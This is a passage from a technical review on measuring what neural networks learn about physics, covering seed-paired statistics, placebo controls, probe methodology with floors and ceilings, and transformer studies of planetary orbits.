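The network with the angular momentum side task had a lower error than the plain network in all five seeds, which would happen one time in 32 if the side task made no difference. The side task reduced the error by 16 to 18% in three seeds, and by 86% and 93% in the two seeds where the plain network did badly. It may mainly prevent occasional bad runs, which an average alone would not reveal.

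Angular momentum beat the placebo in only three of five seeds, and chance alone would produce at least three wins half the time. The placebo looks harmful on average, with a mean of 2.0150, almost entirely because of seed 1341. In the three original seeds it averaged 0.149, close to angular momentum's 0.144. From those seeds alone, one could have concluded that any extra target works equally well. The forecasting benefit over a plain network therefore remains, but the control removes the grounds for attributing it to conservation.

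This placebo also contains real physics. Angular momentum depends on the sideways part of the planet's velocity, and the placebo depends on the part along the line to the star. Both targets supply information about velocity and mass that the network never receives as input. The comparison therefore tests whether conservation matters. Shuffled angular-momentum labels would better test whether the target needs any physical content.

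### Equal information and equal capacity

To separate the effect of the target from that of the information in its labels, Christou and colleagues trained another set of transformers that all received velocities and masses for the observed frames. The mean error was 0.2301 without the side task and 0.1377 with it, but seed 1341 accounts for this entire 40% difference. The side task helped in only three of the five seeds. Excluding seed 1341, the average error was 0.090 without the side task and 0.165 with it.

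Other measurements from these networks were even less favorable. Across twelve test conditions, including the ordinary one, the side task lowered the mean error in only three. It also increased the drift in the forecasts' angular momentum from 0.66 to 15.1, even though the networks had learned to predict angular momentum. So when both networks have the same information, the evidence that the side task improves forecasts is weak, and there is no sign that it improves conservation.

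The side task did not help the transformers learn about force either. Christou and colleagues fine-tuned the position-only networks on 25 force labels per orbit and compared the predicted directions with the true ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment. The average alignment was 0.289 for networks trained with angular momentum and 0.294 for those trained without it.

They ran a capacity control for a separate claim about geometry. Here the transformer predicted positions relative to the star, and an added module of 1.19 million parameters proposed each planet's next movement. The module used distances and relative motions in a way that made its proposal rotate with the whole system. With three seeds, it had reduced the error from 0.2034 to 0.0630. The control module was almost exactly the same size but used ordinary coordinates and had no built-in symmetry.

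On the ordinary test, the geometric module had a much lower mean error than the generic one over five seeds, 0.072 against 0.235, but it had the lower error in only two of the five pairs. When the researchers averaged over twelve rotations of the test systems, the errors were 0.113 and 0.241, and the geometric module had the lower error in four pairs. The transformer without any module had an error of 0.174, lower than the generic module's, so additional parameters alone did not help. The geometric module's advantage over the generic one is best supported on rotated systems, where a built-in symmetry should help most.

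### Pendulum models with matched parts

The same study included models that learn from images of pendulums and springs. The baseline, built on the video model V-JEPA 2, predicted the features of future images and converted them into angles. The physics version estimated the pendulum's state from two images, then computed its motion from a learned energy function. For a simple pendulum over 400 steps, the physics version had an angle error of 0.22 radians, compared with 0.88 for the baseline.

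However, the physics version had other advantages. Its training labels included accelerations, it had $q' = v$ built in, and it used an accurate solver to advance its predictions. Christou and colleagues therefore built two new versions that both had these advantages, with the same starting states and number of parameters (132,609). One derived the acceleration from a learned energy function, and the other output the acceleration directly.

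The energy version had an average angle error of 0.215 radians, and the direct version had 0.248. The direct version kept about 95% of the original improvement without any energy function. This agrees with Gruver and colleagues, who found that second-order structure explained most of the success of Hamiltonian networks. The energy function still helped somewhat, since the energy version did better in all five seeds and its energy drifted about 39 times less.

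In the other systems, the contribution of energy structure varied with the system and the measure, so a claim that it helps needs to name both. For a damped pendulum, the two versions had almost identical angle errors, but the energy version's error in accounting for lost energy was 5.9 times smaller. When networks were trained to predict a double pendulum's next state, the energy version forecast the angles about 3.6% more accurately, but the direct version had the smaller energy error in every seed.

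### Paired differences

The seed determines a network's starting weights and usually the order of its training examples. Two networks with the same seed share these as far as their designs allow, so a seed that is unlucky for one is often unlucky for the other. Subtracting their errors removes some of this shared luck. If the errors have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ across seeds, and correlation $r$, the paired differences have variance

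$$s_d^2 = s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2r s_1 s_2.$$

A comparison of two separate averages ignores the last term.

For the simple pendulum, the energy version's advantage was 0.033 radians, with standard deviations of 0.036 and 0.042 for the two versions. Both versions used the same frozen image model within each seed, and their errors had a correlation of 0.92, so the runs can be compared in pairs. The paired 95% confidence interval runs from 0.012 to 0.054, which is fairly clear evidence of an advantage. Treating the two sets of five runs as unrelated gives a wider interval, from −0.024 to 0.090, which includes zero.

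Pairing helps much less with the orbit errors. The errors of the plain and angular-momentum networks had a correlation of 0.84, but their standard deviations were 1.227 and 0.053, so subtracting one from the other removes little of the variation. The standard error of the difference falls only from 0.549 to 0.529. Pairing helps more after taking logarithms, which compares ratios instead of differences, and the standard error falls from 0.69 to 0.53. Even so, the 95% interval for the ratio of the errors runs from 0.64 to 12, which includes 1, meaning no benefit.

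### How many seeds a comparison needs

The same numbers give a rough estimate of how many seeds to run. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, a paired comparison needs about

$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{s_d^2}{\delta^2}$$

seeds. For separate averages, $s_1^2 + s_2^2$ replaces $s_d^2$. The table applies these formulas to the five-seed results of Christou and colleagues, rounding up.

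| Comparison | Seeds per version, separate averages | Seeds per version, paired |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum: energy function or direct acceleration | 22 | 2 |
| Orbits: angular momentum or no side task | 23 | 22 |
| The same, using logarithms | 18 | 11 |
| Orbits: angular momentum or placebo, using logarithms | 24 | 26 |
| Orbits with equal inputs: angular momentum or no side task, using logarithms | 175 | 262 |

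The formula's estimates are too low when they are very small, because two runs give almost no information about the spread. A more careful calculation for the pendulum gives about five runs. In the last two comparisons, pairing increases the estimate because seeds that went well for one version tended to go badly for the other, though with only five seeds that may be chance. The estimates in the last row are so high because the typical difference was small compared with the variation between seeds. Anyone who cares about an effect of that size would probably do better to find out why some runs fail than to run that many seeds.

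Counting wins is a useful supplement because one very bad run can't dominate the count. If the researcher hasn't predicted the direction in advance, reaching the 5% level takes at least six pairs, all in the same direction. The original result for angular momentum, three wins out of three, would happen by chance one time in eight. The researcher should also choose the number of seeds before seeing the main results, since adding seeds until the difference looks convincing makes a false positive more likely.

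The choice of test cases is a separate source of uncertainty. Christou and colleagues kept their three original pairs of networks fixed and resampled the 16 test systems. The 95% interval for the change in error due to angular momentum ran from −2.75 to 0.02. This just includes zero, so the average benefit was not quite certain even for those networks.

Test cases can also be paired. *Gravity-Informed Neural Networks for Post-Newtonian Binary Dynamics* (2026) compares the same network with and without a physics penalty, orbit by orbit. When the training data included only 500 reference orbits, the network with the penalty was more accurate on 98.4% of the test orbits, and the median ratio of the errors was 17.4. But thousands of test orbits cannot replace additional seeds, because they are all tests of the same trained networks.

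A researcher can also check the whole procedure by running it with no real knowledge, so that any advantage that appears comes from the procedure itself. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) did this for networks whose connections copy those of a real brain. The study labelled a shuffled version of the wiring as "real" and compared it with other shuffled versions. The version labelled "real" came out ahead on average in all six kinds of shuffle, and in five of them the advantage was statistically distinguishable from zero. The bias was largest where the criterion was most selective. A knowledge ablation can be checked the same way by designating one set of shuffled labels as the real knowledge and repeating every step, including the choice of settings and of which networks to keep.

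## Measuring what a network represents with probes

Even a well-controlled comparison of forecasts is a poor guide to what either network represents. In the pendulum study by Christou and colleagues, the physics version forecast angles about four times more accurately than the baseline, but the two image models were internally the same because the physics training had updated only a separate module that took over the forecasting. The features that the two models predicted for future images matched in all eight pairs of models and in 116 further tests with changed parameters.

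To examine the inside of a network directly, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that predicts a known quantity from the network's activations.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

Take a version of the small spring network that receives the block's last two positions and has to predict the next one. A researcher wants to know whether its 32 activations represent the block's velocity, which the network never receives. The researcher runs the trained network on several thousand simulated swings with its weights frozen, and records the activations $h$ at each moment along with the true velocity $v$ from the simulator. On part of these recordings, ordinary regression then finds the 32 weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that make

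$$\hat v = w^{\top}h + b$$

as close as possible to the true velocity. The rest of the recordings provide the score:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (v_i - \hat v_i)^2}{\sum_i (v_i - \bar v)^2},$$

where $\bar v$ is the average velocity. A probe that does worse than always guessing the average gets a negative score.

Neighboring moments of one swing look alike, so each swing should fall entirely in the fitting data or entirely in the test data. *RigidBench* (2026), which tests video models on simulated moving objects, splits its data by video for this reason. A large network also has many layers, and *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) describes fitting a separate linear probe to every layer, with 20 combinations of settings.

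A nonlinear probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network. This matters for a quantity such as energy, which depends on the squares of position and velocity. If a network's activations only copied $q$ and $v$, and the test states were spread symmetrically around rest, a linear probe for energy would score 0. A nonlinear probe could score close to 1, but only because the probe itself computed the squares.

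### When the probe does the computation

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that labelled each word as one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they built a control task in which each distinct word gets a random label that stays the same in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these labels from language, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word has which label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

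| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and was far better at memorising, so the researchers learned almost nothing more about ELMo from the probe's extra flexibility. Shrinking the probe reduced its accuracy only slightly. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably help.

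A probe's accuracy can understate the difference between real and random labels. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a case from Voita and Titov in which a probe reached 97.5% accuracy on real labels and 91.9% on random control labels. Voita and Titov also measured how many bits it takes to transmit the labels using the probe, which reflects how hard the labels are to learn as well as the probe's final accuracy. The real labels took 85 kilobits and the random labels took 470.

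*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success with random labels comes from the probe alone. Its probe, which works by prompting a language model, scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe in the study, although a different test had suggested the opposite. A representation that keeps every word distinct makes random labels easier to learn, so selectivity depends partly on the representation.

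Physical quantities are continuous, and here researchers often shuffle the true values among the examples instead. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeats the shuffle ten times and reports

$$1 - \frac{\text{error on the real values}}{\text{error on the shuffled values}}.$$

With squared errors this nearly reproduces $R^2$, because the best a probe can do with shuffled values is guess the average. Shuffling works well for exposing leaks between the fitting and test data, but it hardly tests a probe's flexibility, since shuffled values have no pattern that carries over to new examples. For the spring, a closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's control would divide the possible states into 100 cells by position and velocity, and give each cell a fixed random number used in both the fitting and test data. A probe that predicts these numbers well could probably compute energy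 from the state by itself.

### Untrained networks and raw inputs

A probe can read information from a network that the network did not learn. Hewitt and Liang also probed a network with random weights that ran on top of ELMo's word representations. A linear probe scored 96.3% on this network and 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer. Selectivity was lower on the random network (20.6 against 31.4), which suggests that the probe there relied more on recognising individual words.

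Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, studied the problem in a simulation whose true state was two numbers. They used fixed random cosine functions to turn the state into 256 inputs, then fed these to a small network that they had either trained to recover the state or left with random weights. Once the network had about 100 activations, a linear probe read the state from the random version as well as from the trained one. This is possible because a weighted sum of many random nonlinear functions can approximate any smooth function of their inputs, including the one that recovers the state.

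Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also ran the regression backwards, predicting the activations from the true state. With 1,024 activations, this reverse $R^2$ was about 0.2 for the random network, 0.78 for a network trained without a penalty on large weights, and 0.99 for one trained with the penalty, although the ordinary $R^2$ of both trained networks was 1.000. The reverse score can measure how much of a network's activity follows the quantity of interest, but it is sensitive to training settings unrelated to prior knowledge. The reverse scores of an informed and an unaided network are therefore comparable only if both networks were trained with the same weight penalty.

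In a knowledge ablation, the researcher should compare each trained network with two baselines by fitting the probe to an untrained copy with the same architecture and inputs, and to the raw inputs. A more flexible probe makes these baselines harder to beat. In *RigidBench*, a nonlinear probe narrowed the gap between a random network and trained video models, especially for an object's position.

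### Information that the network does not use

Information can be easy to read from a network yet have almost no effect on its output, like the perfectly readable energy signal in Liao and Cao's pendulum network, or it can be hard to read and still affect the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both cases in an image model trained to count objects. They replaced activations from one image with those from another that had a different number of objects. In the final layers, probes read the count from the patches that contained objects with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those activations did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the count was much harder to read from the same patches, but replacing their activations did change the answer.

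Only an intervention of this kind can show that a network uses the information a probe finds, and it needs its own checks. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an attempt to change a language model's answers by pushing its activations in the direction that a probe had identified. To check that the method could change answers at all, the researchers also pushed at the point where the model gives its answer. The answer changed in none of 400 cases, so they treated the experiment as uninterpretable, not as evidence that the model ignored the information. Interventions that have an effect also need a comparison, because damaging any part of a network may change its output. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* describes the usual comparison, which is to remove the same number of randomly chosen directions.

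### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A probe score can also be low because the network's inputs don't determine the quantity. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, deals with this by placing each score between two reference points. The researcher first declares which simple inputs, $O$, are too obvious to count as evidence of computation. The floor is the best $R^2$ that any predictor could reach from $O$. The ceiling is the best it could reach from $I$, everything the network receives. For a quantity $T$,

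$$\text{floor} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}.$$

Each numerator is the uncertainty about $T$ that remains, on average, for someone who knows $O$ or $I$. The difference between ceiling and floor is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

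$$U = \frac{R^2 - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

Suppose a probe scores 0.6. With a floor of 0.55 and a ceiling of 0.95, $U$ is $0.05/0.40 = 0.125$, so nearly all of the score was available from the simple inputs. With a floor of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.7, $U$ is $0.5/0.6 = 0.83$, so the network has captured most of the information available from its inputs.

Activations are a function of the inputs, so they can't contain information that the inputs lack. The ceiling therefore holds for every network and every probe. In a simulated world, a researcher can often calculate both reference points from the known rules. Otherwise the researcher must estimate them by fitting strong predictors directly to $O$ and $I$. Garg tries linear regression, a small neural network and two kinds of decision-tree model, picks the best one on one part of the data, and scores it on another.

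In the spring example, the floor for an energy probe can be high. Let $q$ and $v$ vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, with $k = 4$ and a mass of 1, so that $E = \tfrac{1}{2}v^2 + 2q^2$. The position term has four times the coefficient of the velocity term and therefore 16 times the variance, so position alone predicts energy with an $R^2$ of $16/17$, or about 0.94. A network that represented only position would reach this probe score for energy.

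Garg calls this cause of lost headroom "weak target sensitivity". The quantity barely depends on the part the network would have to work out, which here is the velocity, so the floor rises towards the ceiling. It is better to probe velocity itself, since position alone gives it a floor of 0.

Headroom also disappears when the inputs contain too little information about the hidden part, a problem Garg calls weak identification. If the network receives two positions 0.1 seconds apart, each with a random measurement error of 0.05, the velocity calculated from their difference has a typical error of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.05/0.1 = 0.71$, which is larger than the typical velocity of 0.58. The ceiling for velocity then falls from 1 to roughly 0.4, so a probe that scored 0.35 would be close to the best possible.

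### The meta-analysis experiment

Garg tested the method on transformers that had to combine the results of scientific studies. Each example contained 32 simulated studies of one effect. A study's estimate $x_i$ differed from the overall effect because of sampling error, with variance $\sigma_i^2$, and real differences between the studies, with variance $\tau^2$. The transformer received $\sigma_i^2$ but not $\tau^2$. The best weight for each study is $1/(\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2)$, so a good predictor needs to infer $\tau^2$ from how widely the estimates scatter.

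The probe's target was the logarithm of the sum of these weights. Garg declared the sampling variances to be the simple inputs, so a score above the floor required information about $\tau^2$. The transformers trained on data in which real differences between studies mattered most, and the test then used data dominated by sampling error. The table gives averages over five seeds for the largest transformer.

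| | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score ($R^2$) | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered ($U$) | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The raw scores suggest that the representation broke down on unfamiliar data. But the ceiling fell even further, mostly because noisy studies reveal less about $\tau^2$, and the transformer recovered about the same share of what remained. (The shares varied between seeds with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.08, so the small rise means nothing.)

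However, the transformer's predictions got worse. Its error rose from 1.03 to 2.08 times that of an ideal predictor that knows $\tau^2$. Some of this increase is unavoidable, since the transformer has to estimate $\tau^2$ from poorer evidence. The rest could come from later steps that use the information badly, which a probe can't detect.

Garg found equally misleading raw scores in existing models. For scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, the probe scores on two datasets were 0.81 and 0.57. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, so the model had recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%. Other researchers had probed the language model Llama-2 for the coordinates of places in New York City, with scores of 0.22 for its smaller version and 0.36 for its larger one. Predicting the coordinates from short letter sequences in the places' names, without a language model, gave 0.33.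 For places around the world, the names gave 0.61 and the probes reached 0.88 and 0.91, which is much better evidence that Llama-2 represents geography.

### Comparing an informed network with an unaided one

Extra inputs move the reference points, so the raw scores of an informed and an unaided network are not comparable if only one of them receives such inputs. Suppose that stiffness varies evenly between 2 and 6 from one frictionless spring to the next, and the probe's target is the acceleration, $-kq$. The unaided network receives several exact positions, from which it could work out $k$, so its ceiling is 1. Its floor, from the current position alone, is

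$$\frac{\bar k^2}{\bar k^2 + \operatorname{Var}(k)} = \frac{16}{16 + 1.33} = 0.92.$$

A probe score of 0.98 would mean that the unaided network had recovered 74% of the headroom. An informed network that also receives the stiffness $k$ might get the same score, but its inputs include both position and stiffness, which together determine the acceleration. If both count as simple inputs, its floor is 1 and it has no headroom. Leaving $k$ out of the simple inputs would make the two networks' floors equal, but the informed network could then score above its floor just by passing on $k$.

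Extra targets, penalties and built-in structure don't change the inputs, so both networks have the same floor and ceiling on the same test data. Comparing raw scores therefore ranks them the same way as comparing $U$. The ceiling is already set by a predictor that uses every rule, so knowledge stored in the weights can't raise it.

When prior knowledge is injected as extra training targets, the informed network is trained to make those targets readable from its last layer. A high probe score there only confirms that the training worked, and comparing it with the unaided network's score shows little about what a network learns from examples.

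Probing for a related quantity that the network was not trained to predict is more informative than probing for its target. Garg trained a chemistry model to predict the difference between two electron energies of a molecule, then probed for each energy separately. The probes achieved 69% and 82% of the possible improvement over a baseline that used general molecular properties. The researcher could similarly train the spring network to predict total energy and then probe it for velocity.

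The following order of measurements exposes a faulty comparison early:

1. Before looking at any probe score, choose the quantity and the simple inputs, and calculate each network's floor and ceiling on the shared test data. If either network has almost no headroom, this quantity can't support a comparison of what the networks computed.
2. Fit the probe to shuffled values and to a control task. A score clearly above 0 on shuffled values means that the test data have leaked into the fitting data. A high score on the control task calls for a simpler probe.
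3. Probe the raw inputs and an untrained copy of each network. If a trained network scores no higher than its untrained copy, its score is not evidence of learning.
4. Probe the informed network for something it must represent, such as its own training target. If the probe misses even that, its failure on the unaided network means nothing.
5. Probe both trained networks with the same kind of probe, for every seed, and choose the layer on data that play no part in the final score. A score well above the ceiling points to a leak or a wrongly calculated ceiling.
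6. Probe the placebo networks. If they match the informed ones, the content of the knowledge did not cause the difference between informed and unaided networks.
7. Intervene on the activations that the probe relies on, with random directions for comparison. Without this step, the result concerns only what is readable.

### How the choice of floor affects the result

$U$ depends on which inputs the researcher counts as simple, and the data don't determine that choice. For the spring's energy, the floor is 0.94 if position counts as simple and 0 if nothing does. Garg recommends declaring the choice in advance and, where no single choice is obvious, reporting a series of increasingly rich floors. The choice hardly mattered in the chemistry model, where the recovered share for one of the two energies stayed between 69% and 71% across four floors. But in a reanalysis of probes for the board game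 Othello, a richer floor reversed the conclusion about one probe.

When the simple inputs include everything the network receives, the floor equals the ceiling and $U$ is undefined. This happens with the original spring network, which receives $q$ and $v$ directly. A linear probe for energy can still be useful there, because it tests whether the network has put energy into a form that a linear probe can read more easily than it can from raw $q$ and $v$. The result only describes the format of the information, and the fair comparison is with an untrained copy of the network.

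Estimated reference points have errors, and underestimating the ceiling makes a network look better than it is. When Garg estimated the meta-analysis ceiling with linear predictors alone, the estimate on the familiar data fell from 0.82 to 0.63, and the recovered share rose from 0.78 to 0.95. $U$ also becomes erratic when the headroom is small. In one set of artificial conversations, the wording alone predicted a user's education level with 97% accuracy. A probe on a language model's activations reached 93%, which gives a $U$ of −1.17. Garg sensibly compares the raw accuracies here.

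A network can have a very low $U$ because it has discarded something simple. If the spring network's activations represented the size of the velocity perfectly and position not at all, the probe would score only 0.06 against a floor of 0.94, because kinetic energy accounts for just $1/17$ of the variance in total energy. $U$ would then be −15. Garg's alternative version gives the probe the simple inputs along with the activations. That probe would predict energy perfectly here, for a share of 1. The two versions differed by at most 0.02 in the meta-analysis, so the distinction may seldom matter. Both are still worth computing, since a low $U$ alone can't distinguish a network that doesn't represent the velocity from one that has only discarded the position.

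## A worked case from physics: planetary orbits

Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton derived those ellipses from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Both theories predict the same position for a planet next week, but Keyon Vafa explains in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that Newton added ideas that also work on new tasks.

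Three research teams have trained transformers on simulated orbits and asked whether the networks learned Newton's law. The first concluded that its network had not. The second argued that the first team's test had damaged the network. The third found that whether a network learns the law depends on a few simple assumptions built into the training.

### A transformer that forecasts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets and a star between half and five times the sun's mass. They recorded positions every week in half of the systems and every six months in the other half, and assigned each coordinate to one of 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU). They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens (the units in which a transformer reads its input)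 to predict the next position from all the earlier ones. The transformer received no masses, velocities or forces, so in a knowledge ablation it would be the network without injected knowledge.

The model's forecasts were nearly perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Compared with a baseline that assumes every planet stays where it is, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

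### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues tested how the transformer generalises when it has to learn something new from a few examples, rather than looking for Newton's law in its activations. They reasoned that if the transformer has learned how a solar system works, it should treat two situations alike whenever their states are alike. In their test, the inductive bias probe, researchers fine-tune copies of the network (continue their training) on many small artificial tasks whose answers depend only on the state. They then check whether the copies' predictions on new inputs also depend only on the state.

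The simplest example is a walker on a row of five positions. The walker starts at position 1 and at each step moves left, moves right or stays, without leaving the row. The network receives only the moves. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state.

To create a task, the researcher assigns each of the five positions a random label, 0 or 1. A copy of the network then trains on 100 labelled sequences and predicts the labels of others. The labels mean nothing, so what matters is whether sequences that end at the same position get the same prediction. Repeating this with 100 random labellings gives two scores. If $\hat m_D(x)$ is the prediction for sequence $x$ after fine-tuning on task $D$, and $\phi(x)$ is the position where $x$ ends, then

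$$\text{respects state} = P\bigl(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\bigr),$$

$$\text{distinguishes state} = 1 - P\bigl(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\bigr).$$

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are necessary because a network that always predicts 0 respects state perfectly but never distinguishes one state from another.

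The table compares networks that first learned to predict the walker's moves with networks trained on the labelling tasks from scratch. The LSTM and Mamba-2 networks read a sequence step by step and keep a running summary of it.

| Network | Learned the moves first | Respects state | Distinguishes state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | No | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Transformer | Yes | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| LSTM | No | 0.46 | 0.72 |
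| LSTM | Yes | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Mamba-2 | No | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| Mamba-2 | Yes | 0.62 | 0.86 |

Every network that had learned the moves always ranked a legal move first, but the transformer often gave different labels to sequences that ended in the same position. Learning the moves helped it group such sequences. Its score for telling positions apart fell slightly, by little more than the uncertainty in the scores.

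This may be partly because positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same three moves, so a network can predict the next move without telling them apart. When Vafa and colleagues split the second score by whether positions had the same legal moves, the transformer distinguished positions with different moves somewhat better (0.71) than positions with the same moves (0.63). The other networks showed the same pattern, as did networks trained on Othello.

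For orbits, the state consists of relative positions, relative velocities and masses, which vary continuously, so each of the 100 tasks was to predict a random weighted sum of six state variables from 100 examples. Vafa and colleagues compared the transformer with an oracle, a simple model that received the true state. If the transformer generalised from the state, two orbits that got similar predictions from the oracle would also get similar ones from the transformer. This pattern matched poorly between the two models, and the transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

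### From orbits to forces

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it 1% of the true forces as labels. Its predictions were poor. An oracle that averaged the forces at the two most similar labelled states predicted well, so 1% of the forces was enough to predict the rest from the state.

A larger test used the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems, each with one planet and one star. The researchers then ran symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on the transformer's predictions. They repeated the search on five samples, which they called galaxies, and got five different formulas. The first was

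$$F \propto \left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r - 0.24)} + 1.45\right)\frac{1}{1/r + m_2},$$

where $r$ is the distance and $m_2$ the star's mass. The second, $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, depends only on the planet's mass $m_1$ and ignores distance entirely. With the oracle's predictions, the same search found Newton's law, $F \propto m_1m_2/r^2$, in all five samples.

The test cannot establish Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the transformer behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. Each "galaxy" was a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, and all the predictions came from one fine-tuned transformer. Getting five formulas from five random draws suggests that no short formula fits the predictions, so the search returns a different bad fit each time. The result still counts against the transformer, because the oracle's predictions passed the same test.

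The comparison with the oracle is also uneven, because the oracle received both masses, while the transformer could not work out the planet's own mass, $m_1$, from the positions. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path in these simulations, because the star barely moves and the planets don't pull on each other. The training set included two labelled moments from every test system, so the transformer could infer $m_1$ from those, but only by remembering each system separately.

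Another of their experiments largely removes this problem. They trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses that both move around their common center, so the paths do reveal the masses. The formula search again returned an incorrect law, $F \propto m_1/e^r$, instead of Newton's. Hidden masses are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Prior knowledge of Newton's law does not guarantee success on such a task either. In a small test, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 a planet's whole path and 10 of its 450 force values, and asked them to predict the rest. Most of the answers were poor, although the models' training data certainly covered gravity. However, the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces.

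### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it measures

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning can erase the knowledge being tested for, because it changes the network. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size, but froze its weights and fitted a linear probe for the force. They tested the probe on 50 sets of orbits outside the training range and compared it with several alternatives.

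| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw inputs | 0.45 | 65 |
| Linear probe on the frozen transformer | 0.91 | 25 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45 |
| Fine-tuning the whole transformer | 0.05 | 82 |

The frozen transformer therefore held far more linearly readable information about force than its inputs did, and full fine-tuning removed nearly all of it. Fine-tuning changed the weights by about 10% in the deeper half of the network and by under 2% in the early layers. Among the neurons that changed most, the best correlation with the planet's speed or its distance from the star fell by about 0.15, while the best correlation with mass stayed the same.

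Internò and colleagues blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass and most forces were close to one value. A network can fit such narrow data without the full law, so training can overwrite the parts of the network that encode it.

This explanation fits the test on our solar system, which has only one star, but not the formula search, for which Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned on thousands of systems with stars of varied mass. Internò and colleagues also list a higher learning rate for fine-tuning, the setting that controls the size of each weight change. Theirs was 0.001, while Vafa and colleagues tried rates up to 0.0005 and found that 0.0002 worked best, so some of the collapse to 0.05 may come from the higher rate.

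The labelled data may have differed too. Internò and colleagues list 10,000 orbits for fitting the probe, drawn from the same range as the transformer's original training data. If the fine-tuned transformer learned only from the narrow set, the difference between 0.91 and 0.05 combines the effects of freezing the weights and using better labels. A fair comparison would use the same labels for both methods and also probe an untrained transformer, which is not among the listed baselines.

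The frozen transformer's representation of force was also far from exact. A correlation of 0.91 means an $R^2$ of at most 0.83, even when the probe's predictions are rescaled to fit as well as possible. On our own solar system, the correlation for Venus was only about 0.4, and the error for Uranus was about 70%. Internò and colleagues say that the probe recovers the inverse-square law, but their best formula was $0.1/r^2$ plus a leftover sine term. In their simplest formula, $1/(1/r + 1.16)$, the force grows with distance.

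Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested whether total internal energy could be recovered from networks trained to predict the next state of simulated gases. For an exploding star, the networks forecast poorly, and a linear probe on the frozen activations had an average error of 140%. Fine-tuning the whole network gave an error of only 18%, though with a wide spread. The network had apparently learned about energy from the new labels, so the failure of the original training was not visible in the fine-tuned score.

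In the other two gas simulations, the networks forecast well and fine-tuning made little difference. For the outer layers of a giant star, the error was 18% with the frozen probe and 21% after full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore does not always destroy what a network has learned. The practical safeguard is to also fine-tune an untrained copy on the same labels. Vafa and colleagues did this in their tests with the walker, and Christou and colleagues, who also retrained whole networks to predict force, could do the same.

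Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Internò and colleagues, but their original argument contains a partial answer. They rejected internal probes because many different descriptions of the state may be readable from the same network, and a probe cannot show which of them the network uses. In a thread about the study, Vafa (2025) wrote that behavior on new tasks better captures what people want from such models, which is "tools for new problems". On that view, a representation of force has little value if it disappears as soon as someone tries to use it. But this defends the test as a measure of usefulness. A knowledge ablation is meant to show what the network had learned before anyone retrained it, and the objection still applies for that purpose.

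### Adding three assumptions in turn

Liu and colleagues came closest to Blough's original proposal. They added assumptions to the training one after another and examined what the network represented each time. Each assumption reflected something true about the physics, but none was an equation of motion.

Their first assumption was that space is smooth. A transformer given 7,000 bins begins training with no information about which bins are neighbors and must learn this from examples. Liu and colleagues found that, in the transformer Vafa and colleagues had released, the vectors assigned to the bins encode position with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Represented by these vectors, a circular orbit becomes four fuzzy clouds.

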